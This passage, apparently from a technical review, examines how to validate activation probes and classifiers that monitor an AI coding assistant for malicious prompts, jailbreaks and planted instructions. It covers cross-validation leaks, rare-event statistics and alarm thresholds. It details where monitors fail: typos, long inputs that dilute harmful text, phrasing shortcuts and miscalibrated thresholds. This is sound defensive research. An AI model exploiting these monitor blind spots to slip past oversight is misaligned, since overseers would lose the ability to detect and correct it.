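The first three methods can more or less memorise individual cases, and the record-wise split raised their accuracy by 20 points or more, compared with 6 or 7 points for the two linear methods. A developer who relied on the record-wise results would reject logistic regression for being 21 points behind extra trees, but on new people it was only 2 points behind. Accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about 34 points, so an average over 72 people has a standard error of roughly 4 points, and a 2-point difference means little.

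The accuracies on new people may also be slightly too high. Before the comparison, Karbalaie and colleagues ranked the candidate features on pooled data and used the ten best in every experiment. They argue that no information from the test folds influenced this choice. But if the pool included people they later held out, those people's labels helped select the features.

A 2026 preprint, *Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation for Binary Outcome Prediction*, measures the same bias in AUC. Its clinical data are daily oxygenation measurements from 101 infants with extremely low birth weight, 15 of whom had a severe form of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease. For the severe form, the record-wise AUC was 0.078 higher than the AUC from a split by infant. For the disease in any form, which affected 48 infants, the difference was 0.031.

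The researchers then simulated 162 combinations of sample size, prevalence and similarity between a subject's records. The record-wise AUC was too high in all of them, by 0.039 to 0.204. The bias grew when there were fewer subjects, when each subject's records were more alike, and when events were rarer, possibly because a model with few affected subjects to learn from can do well just by recognising them. But even the rarest simulated outcome affected 10% of subjects, a thousand times the prevalence in the coding assistant's traffic, so the size of the bias there is unknown.

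Dividing subjects into ten folds, with all of each subject's data in the same fold, gave almost the same AUC as leaving out one subject at a time, with an average difference of 0.002. The company could therefore train ten monitors instead of thousands if it wanted to leave out users instead of datasets. However, the preprint uses leaving out one subject as the standard for judging the other splits, and that method is also biased.

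### A leak from leaving one case out

Among the 101 infants, leaving out one with severe disease leaves 14 events in 100 cases, so the prevalence in the training data is 14%. Leaving out an infant without it leaves 15 events, or 15%. The average label in training therefore always moves in the opposite direction to the label of the held-out case. With *N* cases and *E* events, it is

(*E* − *y*) / (*N* − 1)

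where *y* is 1 if the held-out case is an event and 0 otherwise.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) demonstrated the leak in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* with a dummy model that ignores every feature and outputs the negative of the average outcome in the training data. It would give each infant with severe disease a score of −0.14 and each of the others −0.15. Every event then ranks above every non-event, so the AUC over the combined predictions is 1. This works with any dataset, however large, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

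Real models tend to predict values close to the training average rather than its negative, so the leak usually makes them look worse. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUC of 0.5, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models averaged 0.48.

To correct this leak, Austin and colleagues remove one more random case from each training set, from the class opposite to the held-out case. Every training set then has the same average outcome. On 49 public datasets, each limited to at most 50 cases, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses, the gain was only 0.005 to 0.021. The leak matters most when the signal is weak, because the model's predictions then stay close to the average outcome.

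The leak can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. A stronger penalty on large coefficients pulls predictions closer to the training average, so the leak lowers the AUC of heavily penalised models most. When Austin and colleagues reanalysed data on complications of cancer immunotherapy, ordinary leave-one-out validation led to a much weaker penalty than the corrected version did.

Leaving out more cases at a time weakens the leak but may not remove it. With 10% events and four cases left out per round, the dummy model still had an average AUC of 0.88. With 100 of 250 to 300 cases left out, it still averaged 0.55. Stratifying the folds removes the leak only if every fold has exactly the same share of events.

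### When whole groups cause the same leak

Austin and colleagues give two conditions for the leak: the average label differs between training sets, and the evaluation combines predictions from different rounds. Leave-one-group-out validation can meet both. If group *g* has *n* cases and *e* events, leaving it out gives a training prevalence of

(*E* − *e*) / (*N* − *n*)

This is lower than the overall prevalence whenever the group's own prevalence is higher.

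The company's twelve datasets avoid the problem because each is half harmful, so the training data is also half harmful in every round. But if six datasets contained only harmful replies and six only harmless ones, five of the eleven training datasets (45%) would be harmful when a harmful one was left out, and six (55%) when a harmless one was. The dummy model's pooled AUC would again be 1, and a model that simply returned the training average would get 0. Fomin's pooled AUC, which comes mostly from single-class datasets, could be distorted in the same way.

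Groups that contain both classes can cause it too. An earlier example had 1,000 events among 10,000 cases in group A and 10 among 10,000 in group B. A score that only identified the group had a pooled AUC of 0.76. In leave-one-group-out validation, a model that returned its training average would give A's cases 0.001 and B's cases 0.1, because each round trains on the other group. Its pooled AUC would be 0.24, although both scores have an AUC of 0.5 within each group.

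Within-group AUC avoids the leak, since a shift that affects a whole round moves its events and non-events together. But in the study of infants, each group is one child with one outcome, so within-group AUC can't be calculated and the evaluation has to combine rounds. The leak may therefore have lowered the AUC that the preprint used as its standard, which would make the record-wise split look more optimistic than it was. The effect was probably small, because leaving out about ten infants at once should have weakened the leak but barely changed the results.

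Austin and colleagues advise against correcting the scores by subtracting each round's training average, because they found cases where this made the results look too good. With whole groups, the engineers could instead discard some training cases in each round until all the training sets have the same prevalence. They should discard non-events when events are scarce.

### How many events an AUC needs

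Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, tested whether AUC becomes unreliable because events make up a small share of the data or because there are few of them. They used data from 3.1 million mental health visits, one per patient, with 149 predictors. A suicide attempt followed within 90 days of 0.92% of visits. They kept the patients' real characteristics and simulated only the outcomes, at prevalences of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%. Training sets ranged from 5,000 to a million visits. They ran 2,500 simulations for each combination of prevalence and training set size, and measured true performance on a separate set of 1.6 million visits.

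The bias in AUC depended on the number of events and was close to zero from about 1,000 upwards, whatever the prevalence. Recall followed the same pattern. The table gives results for logistic regression when the threshold flags about the riskiest tenth of visits:

| Events | Visits and prevalence | Bias in recall | Width of 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 10,000 at 0.92% | −0.019 | 0.235 |
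| 92 | 5,000 at 1.84% | −0.014 | 0.243 |
| 460 | 100,000 at 0.46% | −0.004 | 0.090 |
| 460 | 50,000 at 0.92% | −0.005 | 0.099 |
| 919 | 100,000 at 0.92% | −0.001 | 0.065 |
| 919 | 50,000 at 1.84% | −0.002 | 0.067 |

Doubling the number of visits while halving the prevalence changes little. The widths in the last two rows are also close to what a simple calculation from the number of events gives. If a classifier catches about 60% of events, a sample of 919 events gives a 95% interval 0.063 wide. Rarity therefore makes AUC and recall hard to estimate mainly because it leaves researchers with few events.

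The plain-language summary of *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* concludes that AUC can be used "without concern" when there are at least 1,000 events. That is too broad. The simulations tested datasets with 919 events and then 1,837, with none in between, so 1,000 is only a rough threshold. Minus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome, and that stronger predictors might reduce the number needed. The number also depends on the type of model. Logistic regression did badly when it had more predictors than events, and their results agree with the common guideline of ten events per predictor, or 1,490 events for their 149 predictors.

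A classifier can raise mostly false alarms even when its AUC is estimated reliably. At a prevalence of 0.46%, logistic regression trained on a million visits had a true AUC of 0.863. With a threshold that flagged about the riskiest 5% of visits, it caught 52% of the events, but its precision was 5%, or 19 false alarms for each true one.

The simulation's most serious limitation for the company is that the training and evaluation data came from the same population, with one visit per patient. It therefore measures how well a sample describes the population it came from. The company's twelve datasets contain 12,000 harmful replies, far more than the rule requires, but they provide only twelve observations for predicting performance on a new source.

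### From one held-out hospital to the next

Camelyon17, a dataset of small image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, is an early example of many events from few groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues included it in *WILDS* (2021), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar groups. The task is to detect tumour tissue, which is present in half of the patches. Models train on data from three hospitals, developers use the fourth hospital's data to choose between models, and the final test uses the fifth's.

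A standard neural network had an accuracy of about 93% on new patches from the training hospitals, 85% at the fourth hospital and 70% at the fifth. The fourth hospital supplied about 35,000 patches, so sampling error can't explain the lower accuracy there. CORAL, which trains a network to represent patches from all the training hospitals in a similar way, did slightly better than the standard network at the fourth hospital, with 86%, but reached only about 60% at the fifth. Choosing between the two methods by their accuracy at the fourth hospital would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for the fifth.

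Later papers suggest that the Camelyon17 result is less typical than it seemed and that the drop in accuracy can be reduced. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data in many image collections, but listed Camelyon17 among the exceptions. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Gao, Sagawa and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the tissue stain during training, because hospitals stain their slides differently. Accuracy at the fifth hospital rose to about 90%, which suggests that staining accounted for much of the drop.

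Testing on each of the five hospitals in turn would have shown how much they differ, but five results are still very few. If the hospitals were exchangeable, the result at a sixth would have only about a two-in-three chance of falling between the worst and best of the five.

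## Experiments on monitors tested with unfamiliar inputs

For a monitor, the closest equivalent of a new hospital is a new dataset. Each public dataset of harmful or harmless prompts comes from one research group, company or competition, and has its own wording, formatting and definition of harmful. A monitor tested on a dataset not used in its training must handle all of these differences at once, much as the company's monitor will when it is used on the coding assistant.

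### How a probe is trained

Most of these experiments use probes. A language model represents each token of a text (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at every layer. Fomin reads 4,096 of these numbers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model made by Meta, and builds a detector of malicious prompts in three steps:

1. He runs every labelled prompt through the model and stores the numbers at the last token of the user's message.
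2. He fits one weight to each number, so that the weighted sum is high for malicious prompts and low for benign ones.
3. For a new prompt, he converts the weighted sum to a score between 0 and 1 and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

The language model already computes these numbers when it answers, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. But a probe with thousands of fitted weights can also pick up any other difference between the two classes in the training data, including where a prompt came from.

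Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets in his collection each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the first, and 96.6% of the time using a sparse re-encoding of activations from an earlier layer. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. Most of the datasets contain only one class, so recognising the dataset is usually enough to classify the prompt.

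### Seventeen datasets, one at a time

The collection has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for testing, which left 17 groups. The two AUCs in the first section come from Llama-3.1-8B. He repeated the comparison on three other models:

| Language model | AUC, record-wise split | AUC, one dataset left out at a time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
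| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

From the record-wise results alone, a developer would have no reason to prefer one of these models to another, but the best and worst are nine points apart on new datasets.

The averages hide much larger differences between datasets. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.5:

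| Held-out dataset | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool responses | 98.9% recall |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% recall |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% recall |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% recall |
| Dolly | General questions and tasks | 0.4% false-positive rate |
| Enron | Office emails | 17.4% false-positive rate |

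AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but recall on one is more than twice recall on the other. Recall on a dataset can also depend on the language model. For example, a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the attacks in InjecAgent. Recall on the six datasets with only malicious prompts ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. If a seventh dataset were exchangeable with these six, its recall would have about a 71% chance of falling in that range, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

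Leaving out one dataset may still be too easy a test when a similar one remains in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. In an audit, he also found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts, so copies of a held-out benign dataset's prompts can remain in the training data. False-positive rates on new sources may therefore be higher than he reports.

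### What the pooled AUC leaves out

Fomin's pooled AUC of 0.912 is based on about 2.7 billion pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt, a count estimated from the class shares he reports. Only 2% of these pairs have both prompts from the same dataset, which is the kind of comparison the company needs.

The leak from changing class shares, described in the previous section, is probably small here because Fomin's logistic regression gives the two classes equal total weight. Even so, scores from different rounds may not be comparable.

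On the six datasets with both classes, within-group AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. One of the six is almost entirely malicious. On the other five, the average difference between the record-wise and held-out results was 12.5 points, which is some evidence that the overall gap is not just an artefact of single-class datasets.

For rare events, the operating point matters more than any of these AUCs. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of benign prompts. At those rates, in a million prompts with 100 jailbreaks, it would flag about 60 jailbreaks and 37,000 benign prompts, a precision of 0.16%. Reviewers would read about 620 benign prompts for each jailbreak they found. If 47% of prompts were jailbreaks, precision would be 93% at the same rates.

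The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between monitors. When thresholds were set to flag 3% of benign prompts, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 28.9%. But PromptGuard 2, another Meta classifier, caught 48.5% while flagging 0.4% of benign prompts, and the probe caught 20.4% at that same rate.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and published the study as a workshop paper. The datasets are public and he released his code, so others can check the results. Two follow-up studies also come from Zenity, so they are not independent replications.

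*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), the larger of these experiments, uses 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. With a record-wise split, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.998 and a recall of 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. With whole datasets held out, five types of probe had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92. On the seven held-out datasets with both classes, the linear probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 38.9%, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, these rates would produce about 257 false alarms for each correct detection.

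A familiar source can also produce unfamiliar inputs. David and colleagues added about three small typing errors to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out a full stop. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious prompts. The errors were mostly near the end of the message, where this probe takes its only reading. Probes that combined readings from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point of recall.

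The other follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), avoids the missing AUCs by ranking each held-out dataset's malicious prompts against one fixed pool of benign prompts. This gives an AUC for all nine of its datasets that contain malicious prompts, instead of only the four that contain both classes. The results are easier to compare between datasets, but most of the malicious and benign prompts being compared still come from different sources, so differences in style can still help the probe tell them apart.

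They used this measure to test an improvement that takes little compute. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message, and applied the probe at that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points and the AUC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. An instruction to sort inputs into meaningless classes A and B worked almost as well, raising the average by 3.6 points. On a Qwen model whose AUC was already near the maximum, the gain was only 0.6 points.

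### Recognising the source instead of the harm

Fomin's experiments establish the gap more firmly than its cause. One obvious possible cause is that the classifier recognises datasets, so he looked for features whose weight depended on one particular dataset being in training. By his criterion, 14 of the 50 most important features in the sparse re-encoding were such shortcuts. But removing all 14 changed the average AUC on the datasets with both classes by only 0.1 points, because other features could replace them. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

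Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. Four changed how much each dataset, attack category or class counted in training, and none helped. Training a network to classify prompts while hiding their source improved the overall result by 0.4 points, but the effects on single datasets were large and unstable. Deleting the shortcut features helped most, by 0.7 points, in a test on Gemma-3-27B. The last remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which made the overall result 1.75 points worse. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to help identify attacks too, so a developer cannot simply delete it. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, and a better version of one might still work.

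Changing the prompts themselves gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same two datasets. But a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most pairs of datasets, so those tests did not require understanding harm.

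GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged between 75% and 91% of these rewrites. A separate set contained harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, which coding assistants routinely receive. False-positive rates on that set were between 40% and 80%.

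When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless rewrites, the Llama probes classified at least 96% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on phrasing. That is plausible, but the probes may have classified the rephrased prompts as benign partly because the prompts were unfamiliar. The same probes tended to classify any unfamiliar text as benign, including harmful text. In one test, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmful questions from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset recognised 94.2% of Dolly prompts as benign but detected only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench.

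Those low figures are recall at one fixed threshold, and Wang and colleagues do not report AUC for them. If the probe gave lower scores to all new prompts, it could miss almost every attack and still rank attacks above benign prompts. Their training sets were also very narrow. Fomin trained on 16 datasets at a time and caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench with the same language model. The studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on more sources helps, even if HarmBench remains difficult.

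### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues designed their probes for use in a product, to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for help with cyberattacks. They deliberately made the training, validation and test data differ. The ordinary traffic used for training comes from one Google product, and that used for validation and testing comes from another. The validation traffic excludes coding, while the test traffic is all coding. They also wrote or collected harmless questions about cybersecurity that resemble attacks.

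This is close to the company's situation, since its monitor is also moving to a coding product. But the test traffic differs from the training traffic in both product and subject, so the separate effect of each is unclear from the results.

The weighted error that sets their threshold gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. These weights apply to error rates, not to single errors. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, there are 9,999 ordinary requests for each attack, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

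The largest change in the test data is length. The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long inputs reserved for testing average over 900,000. Kramár and colleagues made the long inputs by adding whole code repositories to short requests. They used a similar procedure for harmful and harmless requests, so length alone does not reveal whether an input is harmful.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False-positive rate, short coding traffic | False-positive rate, long coding traffic |
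|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

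The linear probe's score is an average over all tokens. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens in 900,000 and the rest are code, it gets only 1/9,000 of the weight and barely affects the score. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this many harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones.

The maximum probe takes the highest score anywhere in the text for each of 20 sets of weights and adds these scores together, which avoids dilution. It caught every long attack, but harmless tokens have far more chances to produce a high score in a long text, and the probe flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The rolling-window probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum, so a single odd token has less effect. After training only on short inputs and conversations, it missed 3% of long attacks.

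Training an attention probe on long inputs reduced the miss rate to 1.3% but required 22 times the training resources. Kramár and colleagues therefore favour a better design over more data. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. The error bars are wide, and differences among the best designs were not statistically significant, but the gap between missing 3% and missing 99% of long attacks is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

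The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long inputs, but a company using it on long sessions would not have learned this from the number of alarms. The probe flagged only 0.5% of long harmless inputs, a lower rate than on short ones, so the low number of alarms would have looked reassuring. The failure is also not apparent from the probe's overall test error of 6.2%, because that weighted average includes much better results on ordinary traffic.

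The rolling-window probe would still raise mostly false alarms if used on its own. At its rates for short inputs, if one request in 10,000 were an attack, it would flag 91 attacks and about 7,000 harmless requests in a million, a precision of 1.3%. It also flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions. If these made up 5% of the coding assistant's traffic, they would cause about a third of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Doing this for about 8% of inputs gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars overlap.

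The study's data are private, and each planned change occurs only once, a weakness it shares with Camelyon17, whose test data come from a single hospital. The study shows that a change in length can make a probe fail and that a different probe design can prevent this. It is still unknown whether the same design would work for another new product or another kind of long session.

### Transfer to other domains and models

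Some probes have worked fairly well on new data. In David and Fomin's study, probes tested on a source left out of training had an AUC of 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen, even without the added instruction. On Gemma, the AUC was 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) also reports good transfer to HarmBench from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but much weaker transfer on Qwen2-7B. However, the paper used only 100 prompts of each kind, and its harmless test prompts were school mathematics problems, which are easy to distinguish from harmful requests.

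Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested transfer between datasets and between language models. One task was to predict whether another classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, would classify a model's reply as unsafe. Ordinary probes had an AUC of 0.965 on replies to BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, and 0.886 on replies to Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other, for the same language model, had an average AUC of 0.783 over the two directions.

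A probe normally works only on the model it was trained on, because other models arrange their activations differently. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each text by how closely its activations resemble those of several hundred fixed reference texts, so a probe trained on these similarities can run on another model. In the safety task, moving to a new model lowered the AUC from 0.949 to 0.864 on BeaverTails and from 0.875 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat. Probes that predicted the correct answers to trivia questions lost almost nothing on most datasets. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUC, particularly in the safety task.

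When both the model and the dataset changed, performance depended on which dataset the probes were trained on. Probes trained on Toxic-chat had an AUC of 0.796 on BeaverTails, but those trained on BeaverTails had an AUC of only 0.651 on Toxic-chat. The real conversations in Toxic-chat resembled the reference texts from BeaverTails less closely, which may explain part of the difference. The company is attempting the harder transfer, from curated data to real traffic.

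Few of these experiments used test sets in which events were rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) varies the number of events in training, sometimes alongside 1,750 non-events, and tests probes on text messages after training them on email spam, but half of the cases in its test sets are events. Bakker and Louizos encountered rare events unintentionally when they ran their safety probes on newer language models, which gave unsafe replies to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the BeaverTails prompts. Their test sets had 200 prompts, so each would contain roughly two to ten events. For one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, so the probe could be useless or fairly good.

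## Experiments on whether an alarm threshold holds

A monitor in use has one fixed threshold. The company with the coding assistant would set it using data it already has, for example so that 1% of harmless replies raise an alarm, and hire enough reviewers to handle the alarms it expects. But the false-positive rate in use can be far from 1% even if the monitor ranks replies as well as it did in the tests. The company may have measured the rate per reply while its reviewers handle whole conversations, or set the threshold on too few cases. The traffic or the language model may also have changed since then.

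### From single steps to whole tasks

An agent may take ten steps to complete a task. Suppose a monitor checks every step, and one alarm is enough for a person to review the whole task. The alarm unit is then the task, and a harmless task escapes review only if all its steps do. If each of *n* harmless steps has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the false-positive rate per task is

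1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 5% per step, this comes to 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. With a false-positive rate of 1% per reply, the coding assistant's monitor would flag about 40% of harmless conversations with fifty replies. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a rate of 0.02% per reply.

The steps of one task usually resemble each other, so their errors are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if a task has *n* steps and each has a false-positive rate of *p*, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from *p* to *np*. With ten steps and a 5% rate per step, that share is 5% if false alarms always occur on all ten steps of a task together, and 50% if no task has more than one. Two monitors with the same AUC and the same false-positive rate per step can therefore create very different amounts of work, and testing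 them on more single steps won't reveal the difference.

Developers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole tasks. They take the highest score in each harmless task and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents while they work, does this, so its limit on false alarms covers a whole run however many steps the agent takes. *ConfGuard* (2026) compared the two approaches in a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. A threshold set on single time windows missed its false-alarm target of 5%, while one set on whole machine histories met it on both datasets.

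### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

Setting thresholds on whole tasks leaves developers with far fewer data points, because a task with fifty steps now counts once. The smallest workable number follows from a short argument. Suppose the developers take *m* harmless tasks that played no part in training, and raise an alarm only above the highest score among them. They want the true false-positive rate to be at most *α*. It can exceed *α* only if none of the *m* tasks has a score in the top share *α* of all harmless tasks. Each task misses that top share with probability 1 − *α*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *α*)ᵐ. If the developers accept a risk *δ* of exceeding their target, they need (1 − *α*)ᵐ ≤ *δ*, or

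*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05. The last column of the table gives the numbers for a weaker guarantee.

| Target false-positive rate | Harmless tasks needed for 95% confidence | Harmless tasks needed for the rate to hold on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), on image generators that reproduce their training images, uses the weaker guarantee, which requires 1/*α* − 1 cases. This guarantee limits the false-positive rate averaged over all the calibration sets the developers could have drawn, so a single threshold can exceed the target. With a 5% target, a threshold set on 19 cases has a 38% chance of doing so. The paper also shows that dividing the allowed rate among 18 steps, instead of using the maximum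 across them, raises the minimum from 19 cases to 359 for the same target.

With more harmless tasks than the minimum, developers can lower the threshold until a few of them exceed it. If they let the target percentage exceed it, such as ten out of 1,000 for a 1% target, the true false-positive rate can still exceed the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets and a 5% target. The true rate exceeded 5% about half the time, and cross-validation did not help. They instead calculate, for each possible threshold, the probability that its true rate is above the target, and use the lowest threshold for which that probability is at most *δ*. For 1,000 tasks, a 1% target and 95% confidence (*δ* = 5%), only four tasks may exceed the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson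 classification* (2018) adds that the minimum applies only to the held-out harmless tasks, not to the training data.

All of this assumes that the calibration tasks and the tasks in use are independent draws from the same distribution. The company's 12,000 harmless test replies exceed the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1% per reply, but they come from twelve datasets, none of which includes replies from the coding assistant.

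*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) describes an alarm threshold that failed badly. The classifier is meant to detect emails in which an agent passes on instructions that someone planted in its records, and it scores each reply by how closely the text resembles those records. Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies, none of which raised an alarm. If those replies were independent, the false-positive rate would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On another 192 legitimate replies, the classifier flagged 15 (8%) when one language model wrote them and 69 (36%) when another did.

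The first 192 replies came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies each. If the templates are the independent units, the absence of alarms shows only that fewer than about 12% of templates like these would raise one. The second set kept the same four kinds of task but used new templates and record formats, so the distribution had also changed.

### Four monitors with locked thresholds

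Gao put monitors through the whole procedure in four settings. In each, Gao trained a probe, a comparison monitor that used only visible information such as the text, and a monitor that combined the two. Separate harmless cases then set thresholds for false-positive rates of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. Once the thresholds were locked, Gao applied them to test data. These are the results for the combined monitors:

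| Setting | Event | Alarm unit | Harmless units for setting the threshold | AUC | Recall at the 5% threshold | False-positive rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | A high-stakes request | Request | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |
| LASR | The model refuses a request | Request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% |
| AgentDojo | An agent obeys a planted instruction | Ten attempts at one case | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 0% |
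| ST-WebAgentBench | A web agent fails its task | Task template | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The MUP monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but a recall of only 64%, partly because its calibration set was small. With only 69 harmless requests, the threshold had to be the highest score among them. This was stricter than necessary, giving a false-positive rate of 0.7% when 5% was permitted. The text-only monitor's AUC was less than two points lower, at 0.940, but its recall at the 5% threshold was only 38%. A developer who looked only at the AUCs might have thought the probe hardly worth adding.

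LASR had enough harmless requests that eleven scored above the threshold. Of its 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the original training data, but the combined monitor's recall was almost the same on the other 762, at 71%. The monitor would still be useless to the company at this threshold, because at a prevalence of one in 10,000, a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 2.4% mean about 340 false alarms for each true one. Gao did not set thresholds for targets below 5%, so the experiment does not show how these monitors would behave at the false-positive rates that rare events require.

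In AgentDojo, the agent tried each case ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the alarm and a detection if any unsafe attempt did, so one case can count toward both rates. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUC of 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% threshold it detected only four.

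Those figures use different units, since the AUC compares single attempts and the recall counts cases. The threshold also depended on very few cases. With 100 harmless cases, the method sets the 5% threshold at the second-highest score, so two harmless cases with unusually high scores can raise the threshold above the score of every event.

At a target false-positive rate of 10%, the other AgentDojo monitors failed in the opposite direction, raising too many false alarms. A probe that read only the last token raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The agent, attack and benchmark stayed the same, but the test used different user tasks, which was apparently enough to roughly double the false-positive rate.

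The choice of alarm unit also affected the AgentDojo results. When Gao used a single attempt per case, only four of the ten possible choices of attempt left enough harmless cases for a 5% threshold. Across those four, the text-only monitor's recall ranged from 5% to 36%.

No finite threshold was possible in ST-WebAgentBench. The test data contained 2,237 steps, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target. The procedure therefore set the threshold at infinity and the monitor raised no alarms, which would look like a perfect false-positive rate on a dashboard. With the weaker guarantee, the company could have used the highest of the 23 scores as a threshold for a 5% target, but the false-positive rate would have had a 31% chance of exceeding 5%.

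Gao also found that a monitor can improve at its alarm threshold while its AUC gets worse. For LASR, Gao retrained the probe to rank well only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This does not establish a reliable way to train monitors, because Gao had already seen the test results when trying it, and a similar attempt for the 5% threshold reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

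The study does not estimate how often monitors fail. Gao analysed MUP and LASR after seeing earlier results on them. The two agent studies followed plans fixed in advance, but each used one small language model, and AgentDojo had only 38 of the 40 event cases its plan required. Gao had also required 80% recall at both thresholds. No monitor met this requirement, but Gao describes it as a project rule, not a general standard.

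### A new model under an old probe

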